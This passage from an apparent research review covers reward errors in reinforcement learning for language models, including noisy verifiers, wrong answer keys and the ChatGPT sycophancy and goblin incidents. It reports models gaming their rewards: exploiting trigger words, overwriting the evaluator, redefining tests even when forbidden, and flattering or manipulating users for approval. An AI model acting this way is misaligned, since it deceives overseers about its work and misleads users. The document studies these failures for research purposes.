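| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of step scores, only when all responses are wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
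| VeriGate's summed scores on every problem | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% and 12% for their two model sizes. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so a small improvement on a hard benchmark counts heavily. In percentage points, the average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Most of the 3.0-point gain came from AMC, a set of school competition problems. The smaller model's lead over Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, was 1.2 points.

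They also trained the small model only on MATH problems where all its responses had been wrong after one pass of GRPO. On the MATH test problems, training with the verifier alone gave 20.0%, the product of step scores 36.4%, and VeriGate 35.0%. Step scores clearly helped when the verifier could reward almost no responses. Ordinary GRPO on the full training set did better than all three, at 39.8%, and is a simpler option if easier problems are available.

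FAPO uses step judgements for the opposite purpose, to reduce the reward for right answers with bad reasoning. A sound solution with a right answer earns 1, a flawed one with a right answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average, so the treatment of flawed solutions changes as the model improves:

| Group of eight | Average reward | Flawed solution's reward minus the average |
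|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.25 | −0.25 |

While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, training encourages solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps, as an improvement over wrong answers. It automatically switches to discouraging these flawed solutions once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every response during training, so Ding and colleagues used its labels to train a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge earned a reward for correctly classifying a solution as flawed or not, and lost up to one point depending on how far its guess at the first error's position was from the true position. This penalty reduced the reward for labeling a solution flawed without locating the error.

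With this judge, FAPO reduced the share of flawed solutions among right answers. It also raised accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on a set of difficult science questions, at nearly every checkpoint and without lengthening responses. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence than the drop in flawed solutions, because a model can lower the flagged share by writing errors that the judge misses. But the judge can only take reward away from answers that the verifier has accepted, so an empty promise to solve the problem step by step would still earn −1.

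## Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

Process reward models misjudge steps, and the simpler checkers that mark final answers also make mistakes. The answer key may be wrong, or the checker may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form or accept a wrong one. Finer credit assignment within a response can't correct a wrong score.

Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that it rewards, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of right responses that it rejects. If its errors depend on nothing except whether the response is right, a response earns on average

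ρ⁺ + J · r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Here r* is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and J is Youden's index, a standard measure of a test's accuracy, not the expected reward that training maximizes. The first term is the same for every response, so the baseline removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J.

In the search example, suppose the verifier rewards 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, whatever the query was. J is then 0.6. A good query is rewarded 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of the time and a bad one 22%. The baseline is 0.34, so a good query's average advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Training still favours good queries on average, but it penalises 54% of them instead of 40%. Individual advantages vary about as much as before, so training needs nearly three times as many samples to distinguish good queries from bad ones with the same confidence.

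Real verifiers differ in which errors they make. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. In another audit, 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were right, and most often the checker had rejected them over language, formatting or notation.

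### What random errors should do

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these rates imply for GRPO. They treat each prompt as a choice between right and wrong solutions, where p is the probability of a wrong one. With many small updates at learning rate η, p changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong solutions gradually disappear, and errors only slow this down. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the verifier rewards right and wrong answers equally often and the model drifts without direction. If J is negative, wrong solutions take over.

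Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while they flipped test results at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the theory predicts the same final accuracy only under unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi report 20.8% accuracy with perfect rewards. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

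The formula gives a possible reason for the difference between those two runs. Suppose 80% of the model's programs are wrong. With ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, σ is 0.47. With the two rates swapped, J is still 0.3 but σ is 0.37, so learning is about 29% faster. False positives slow learning more here because there are more wrong programs to accept. On problems that the model solves 80% of the time, false negatives slow it more. This may be why researchers disagree about whether avoiding false positives should be a verifier's top priority. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its experiments with swapped rates do not establish a general preference.

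In other experiments, models tolerated many random errors. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When the rewards were reversed for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best reward on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, although most settings were run only once.

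Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. The only property of the model in the formula is its current success rate, so the formula cannot explain why the same errors make one model collapse and not another.

The damage also depends on whether errors affect whole groups or individual responses. Flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered performance by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. GRPO's normalization probably contributes to this difference. If all eight responses to a prompt are right, flipping the whole group leaves every reward equal, and the model learns nothing from it. Flipping one response's reward gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. At a flip rate of 10%, 57% of such groups contain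 at least one flip, so many prompts that should have no effect produce random updates.

Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when training penalizes drift from a reference model. The errors weaken the reward's effect by a factor of J but leave the penalty at full strength, so training settles closer to the starting model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty, a fixed training time and no clipping of probability ratios. Random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

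### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some results seemed to show that the reward hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They also trained on answer keys they believed to be entirely wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that this training led to gains of up to 24 points.

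A random reward has a J of zero, so a steady improvement has to come from some other part of training. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which cancels only updates that would move a token's probability ratio further outside its allowed range. Suppose the upper limit on the ratio is 1.2. A token that starts at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 108%. Clipping therefore cancels some of this token's penalties but none of its rewards. A token that starts at 10% reaches the limit at 12%, and clipping cancels its further rewards. Random rewards and penalties no longer balance, and the model moves towards what it already tends to write.

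Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining to reason often in a style that resembles program code. If its solutions in that style are more often right than its other solutions, making the style more frequent raises accuracy even though the rewards contain no information. In 2019, Choshen and colleagues gave a translation model a constant reward, which similarly raised the probability of words that were already likely.

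If this account is right, the gain should depend on the model's habits. Consistent with this, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same kinds of reward. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for that last result. When given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's pretraining data probably included many of these problems, and reinforcement learning may only have made the answers easier to recall. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers that trigger these memorized answers. But it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards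 as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account. It argues that the bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. It also reports gains for models outside the Qwen family, which leaked test problems in Qwen's data can't explain. It proposes that strong models benefit and weak ones do not. The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so the disagreement remains open. Making only one update from each batch would be a useful test, because every probability ratio would be 1 and clipping would have no effect. Any remaining gain would then need another explanation.

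### Answer keys that were really wrong

Shao and colleagues built their wrong answer key from answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the official ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the official key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program did not recognize that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

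The researchers then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, a program compared these with the supposedly wrong answer, and GPT-5 reviewed the answers that still looked wrong. The researchers inspected samples of 100 by hand and improved the instructions until a new sample contained no errors. The checks removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems, each paired with a wrong answer.

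They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again with GRPO. With the truly wrong key, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with a correct key on MATH, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. The model trained on the wrong key did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. Its responses were 5% to 24% shorter than those of the model trained on the correct key.

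Even so, the model earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong key than on the correct one. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so it was already inclined to give them. Someone who watched only the reward would have thought the run with the wrong key was going far better.

In another run, the key was a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 for every problem. Accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the model's starting level. This seems inconsistent with the formula of Rad and colleagues. A random key matches right answers about as rarely as wrong ones, so J is close to zero and the model should have drifted. Shao and colleagues' random rewards also have a J of zero, yet they raised the same model's accuracy. One possible reason for the fall is that fractions and formulas could never match the key, so training penalised them even when they were right. Rewards were also extremely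 rare. When one of 16 responses matches by luck, its advantage is +3.87, so a few chance matches can have large effects.

J also fails to predict the result of training with the truly wrong key. This key never rewards a right answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is negative, which should drive accuracy towards zero. But with one attempt per problem, the model did slightly better than before training. The theory describes the training problems one at a time. The model learns a mistake on one problem from each wrong key, and little of this carries over to new problems, but the habit of putting the answer in a box does.

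Zhu and Kang's correction therefore settles only part of the dispute. It shows that the keys in the earlier experiment contained useful information, and that keys that are actually wrong greatly reduce accuracy. It doesn't explain the gains from random rewards, because those rewards did not use an answer key and so could not have included right answers by mistake.

They also studied human errors in BIRD, a widely used data set for translating questions into database queries. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 items, a second checked each correction, and they repeated this until they agreed. They had to correct 372 items, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were then trained on either the original or the corrected sample. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on test questions that others had already corrected. This loss is substantial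 and a good reason to check the data, though it is much smaller than one might expect when most items in the key had errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J is an average over all responses, so two verifiers with the same J can have opposite effects. The next table uses the earlier verifier that accepts 60% of the wrong answers that follow bad queries and makes no other mistakes. Of every 100 responses, 60 are wrong, 40 after bad queries and 20 after good ones. The verifier accepts 24 of those 60 wrong answers, so its ρ⁺ is 0.4 and its J is 0.6.

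| Verifier | J | Good queries rewarded | Bad queries rewarded | Good query's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 60% | 20% | +0.20 |
| Random errors | 0.6 | 46% | 22% | +0.12 |
| Errors only after bad queries | 0.6 | 60% | 68% | −0.04 |

Random errors slow the model's learning. With the verifier in the last row, the model's accuracy falls from 40% towards 20% while its reward rises from 64% towards 68%.

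Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the question or on some property of the response. They compared systematic errors with other errors in a controlled experiment. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the true answer, and built specific faults into the verifier. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

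| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
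| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The 85.6% and 0.6% for Qwen come from two separate runs that both started at about 20.6%. The summary in *Checking the Checkers* might wrongly suggest that the model learned the task and then forgot it.

The two trigger words led to different habits. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of a mostly sound solution. Once nearly every response earned a reward, the rewards within a group no longer differed and the model stopped improving. With "python", the model wrote what looked like program code, followed by a made-up number as its output. The reward reinforced everything in these responses, including the made-up number.

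Egashira and colleagues propose two factors that decide the result. One is how often the model writes the trigger before training. The other is whether responses with the trigger are better or worse than average by the true reward, which they call the conditional advantage. They trained one model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Four examples with OLMo show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
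|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

In the last case, the model kept repeating its instructions and never answered. In the third, it dropped the phrase and learned the task. The two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, and one was only about twice as common as the other. That seems a small difference to explain why one run reached near-perfect accuracy and the other failed completely, especially since a response with either phrase always earned a full reward. Repeating the instructions may have been an easier habit to learn. With one run per phrase, conditional advantage and frequency can indicate a tendency but can't predict a particular result.

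The collapse also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training took much longer, but neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. This makes sense because a trigger that always works earns more reward than solving the problems honestly, while one that works 80% of the time earns less than getting 85% or 90% of them right. The model only has to keep producing honest solutions long enough for training to favor them. A third model, previously trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and so was never rewarded for it.

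A lower error rate does not necessarily make a verifier safer. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, particularly for OLMo. Errors on only one side pull the model away from the right answer, because it is no longer in the middle of the accepted range.

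Systematic false negatives did much less harm because the model can avoid them by writing something else. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, although the verifier had at first rejected nearly all their right answers.

These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but real judges have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run where the judge accepted responses that merely sounded like the start of an argument, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, training against a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to write nothing.

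### Leaky tests

Some persistent errors cause less damage. Software tests often accept wrong programs because they don't try every input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks in two public benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution. Training could plausibly exploit these errors, since the same wrong program passes every time.

Gupta and Joshi compared training with leaky tests to training with better ones. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The amount of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps.

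A likely reason is that each task's tests had different gaps. A program that passes one task's tests by ignoring negative numbers gets no reward on a task that tests them. "Certainly" worked on every problem, so each success made the next one more likely. The leaky tests had no such common trick, or at least the model found none. The harm may also have been smaller than it looked, since in an inspected sample of these false positives, only about half of the programs were wrong.

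Tests become much more dangerous if the model can change them. In one experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems. Overwriting the evaluator is a trick that works on every task, which the leaky tests did not offer.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's error rates are known, it seems natural to correct the reward for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r with

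(r − ρ⁺) / J

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to −0.17. On average, a right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a wrong one earns 0. In the search example, a good query's average advantage returns to 0.20. But the correction enlarges the noise as much as the signal, and it still penalises 54% of good queries.

The forward correction needs only ρ⁻. It multiplies a response's update by ρ⁻ if the verifier accepted the response and by ρ⁻ − 1 if it didn't, which gives +0.3 and −0.7 here. The multiplier averages zero for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues prove that the resulting update points in the same direction as one with perfect rewards.

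If the errors are random, the uncorrected update also points in the right direction on average, because its average is the true gradient multiplied by J. The backward correction divides by J, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The forward correction subtracts 0.7 from every reward, which is an ordinary baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO's normalization would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues apply them after normalization.

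The corrections may still help in practice. If training also penalizes drift from a reference model, dividing by J restores the balance between that penalty and the reward. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with real verifiers. In the last two rows, a small language model rechecked answers that the rules had rejected.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
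|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.3 | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 41.1 | 15.9 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 29.6 | 8.7 |
| Rules, with rejected answers reinstated on a second opinion | 30.1 | 39.3 | 14.1 |
| Forward correction, with ρ⁻ estimated from second opinions | 33.7 | 43.1 | 17.3 |

Reinstating rejected answers should have reduced false negatives, but all three models did worse than with the rules alone, probably because the second check also accepted some wrong answers. The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.1 points over the rules. However, the corrected runs also skip part of GRPO's usual normalization, so the gain could come from that change rather than from the estimate of ρ⁻. A fair control would skip the same normalization but leave the rewards uncorrected.

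Training on the judge's rewards left Llama worse than it started. Random errors with a positive J should not cause this, so J alone may not predict whether training on a judge's rewards will help.

Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every response. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of real verifiers. They tested a verifier that rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The run with the forward correction reached an average of 31.9, while the uncorrected run ended at 17.6, below the 20.3 before training. The correction therefore appears to tolerate some dependence on format. But this verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the model could not learn to get more wrong answers accepted by changing format.

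The backward correction can worsen the effect of an exploitable error. For the verifier in the last row of the search table, ρ⁺ is 0.4 and J is 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 widens the bad queries' lead in average reward from 0.08 to 0.13, so training moves towards them faster. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against this kind of error.

A wrong answer key violates the assumption too, because its errors correlate with the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for a key that was half wrong, and it did no better than plain GRPO. Four other variants, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, did not help much either. All of them remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO with a correct key. On the database queries, the forward correction was still 5.1% to 16.3% behind training on corrected data. Rechecking the key was the only remedy that worked.

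### Finding the accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed when accepted errors take over. They assume a verifier that never rejects a right response. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of right responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. If the model follows the exact gradient of the verifier's reward, q grows whenever

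(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so the more often accepted errors earn the reward, the more strongly it reinforces them. The first term depends on what the responses have in common. For example, if learning to write tidy, confident solutions makes right answers more likely but convincing wrong ones more likely still, the first term is positive and q grows faster. If learning to solve problems moves the model away from the errors, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second.

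Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. A program that passes all the available tests may be right for every input, or it may fail on one that the tests omit. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients are identical in both cases, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two, even with more logging or a longer run. For the same reason, no method that uses only this record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers.

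The proof covers every conceivable pattern of errors, but in practice some errors are obvious. Anyone can see that a response consisting only of "Thought Process:" doesn't solve the problem, but this knowledge comes from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues propose to obtain it through audits, which recheck some of the accepted responses with a more reliable method. Training then uses the results to make wrongly accepted responses less likely and right ones more likely. They report that this correction reversed the trend in a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell.

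Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten overcame most of the effect of the faults that had stopped models from improving. For "python", one in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, most models kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct solutions. The faulty verifier then rewarded every response and no longer provided a learning signal, and the models learned the arithmetic from the perfect one.

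## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

Researchers built the verifier faults that rewarded "Certainly" and "python", but OpenAI has twice found that its ordinary training of ChatGPT had encouraged an unintended habit. The first was flattery, in April 2025, and the second was frequent mention of goblins, which it noticed that November.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users too readily. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that day it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

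OpenAI wrote in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

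Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As a hypothetical example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.20 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.08. The frank reply still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training begins to favour it.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The results of automatic behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to release it. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because such trials also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a high rate of thumbs-ups can't reveal that a model has learned to earn them by flattery.

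Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to holding back a model over its behaviour even when user trials look good, giving more weight to experts' impressions, and letting volunteers try some models early. These steps make a bad reward easier to notice. OpenAI also said it was revising how it uses feedback, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would change the reward itself.

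### Hearts for saying goodbye

OpenAI's accounts don't compare models trained with and without the thumbs reward, but researchers at Meta ran a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training, and randomly assigned users to them.

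| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it replied with one farewell after another. In the reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts when a conversation ends.

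Part of this may be a credit assignment error that happened before the chatbot's training. A user who gives a heart at the end of a conversation may be thanking the chatbot for the whole exchange, but the heart is recorded only for the last reply, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly. Dividing the chatbot's reward more precisely among its tokens would not have fixed this, because the reward already contained the error and the credit would have gone to "bye".

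But farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" still got hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would increase the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed, which is closer to what happened with GPT-4o. Users' approval really did rise, while the helpfulness score fell. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports a more serious result from simulated conversations, in which models learned to get good ratings through manipulation that standard evaluations may not detect.

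### Tracing the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52%. The level didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found a pattern.

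At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per reply with it as without it. The prompt could explain some of that difference, but mentions were also increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

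The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare replies from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. The tendency was probably real, because if each dataset were an independent coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more.

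Developers can make the same kind of comparison before a habit spreads. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1. Its developers listed features such as emojis, reply length and the phrase "I feel like", and checked whether each was more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones. Emoji use still spiked in versions 11 and 12. A reward model rated version 12 better than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers then changed their data and rating guidelines, and emoji use came back down.

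Such a list covers only features that someone has thought of, and "goblin" probably would not have been on it. A program could test every word instead, but with 50,000 words and a 1% significance level, about 500 would be false positives.

### Spread to other contexts

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. One would expect this if training had changed something that all contexts share. Suppose the word "goblin" appears in 4% of Nerdy replies and 0.05% of others, and training adds 0.7 to its log-odds everywhere. Both rates then roughly double, to nearly 8% and 0.1%.

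Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the habit in a controlled experiment. They used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to train small models on replies that always included "Goblin". Each time, they trained with one of 15 system prompts and then tested with the others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap between these two rates was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

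Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt, and that training on a prompt close to the default changes this persona, so the learned habit spreads. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's hidden vectors from their position under the default prompt. Habits stayed more confined when this distance was greater before training, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models over four kinds of habit. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) lists rival explanations, including that training teaches only a surface style.

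By this account, a nerdy persona should have confined mentions of goblins fairly well to responses that used it, and in absolute terms it did. Zhao and colleagues measured differences in percentage points, while OpenAI measured relative growth. A habit that is 78 times as common with a personality as without it is still mostly confined to that personality, even if both rates double.

Reinforcement learning on programming problems did not confine the learned behavior to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B under a "Programmer" prompt, with a checker that a program could fool by redefining the tests. The model submitted a wrong solution using this trick in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade the trick.

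A trick that works on every problem may also be easier to reinforce than correct answers, which differ from problem to problem. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a small model learned 64 multiplication problems with a reward that also accepted some wrong answers. Correct answers to different problems had almost nothing in common on the study's measure of coherence (+0.03), unlike a wrong answer that the reward accepted on every problem. A goblin metaphor can fit almost any topic, so rewards for it on many prompts could similarly add up.

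As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues tested training under one prompt while penalizing any change in the model's replies under the default prompt. In the supervised experiment, this cut Llama's goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%. In the programming experiment, the trick almost disappeared under every prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training.

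But the trick also disappeared under the training prompt, where it still earned a reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty gave the model fewer chances to discover it. The programming result therefore doesn't show that the penalty can confine a rewarded style to one context, which is what OpenAI needed for the Nerdy personality. The supervised result gives more reason to think it can.

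### Replies that became training data

Shared parameters are only part of OpenAI's explanation. The company also describes a loop:

1. The Nerdy reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring replies contain "goblin".
3. The model writes the word more often during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's replies as examples for supervised training.
5. A model trained on those examples writes the word still more readily.

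Supervised training on selected replies assigns credit even more crudely than GRPO. It works like REINFORCE with no baseline and a reward of 1 for each reply the developers keep and 0 for each one they discard, so it never penalizes any token. If a training example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model also learns the word "goblin" as part of its ordinary style.

A small preference can quickly make a word much more common this way. Suppose 1% of replies contain the word, and the selection keeps these replies 1.5 times as often as others. About 1.5% of the selected examples then contain it. If the model learns to use the word at that rate and the process repeats, the share reaches about 7% after five rounds.

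OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned up too often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. These findings are consistent with the loop, but they don't show how much it contributed, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause and may also have included the faulty reward.

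OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's replies dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

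### Wrong credit or wrong reward?

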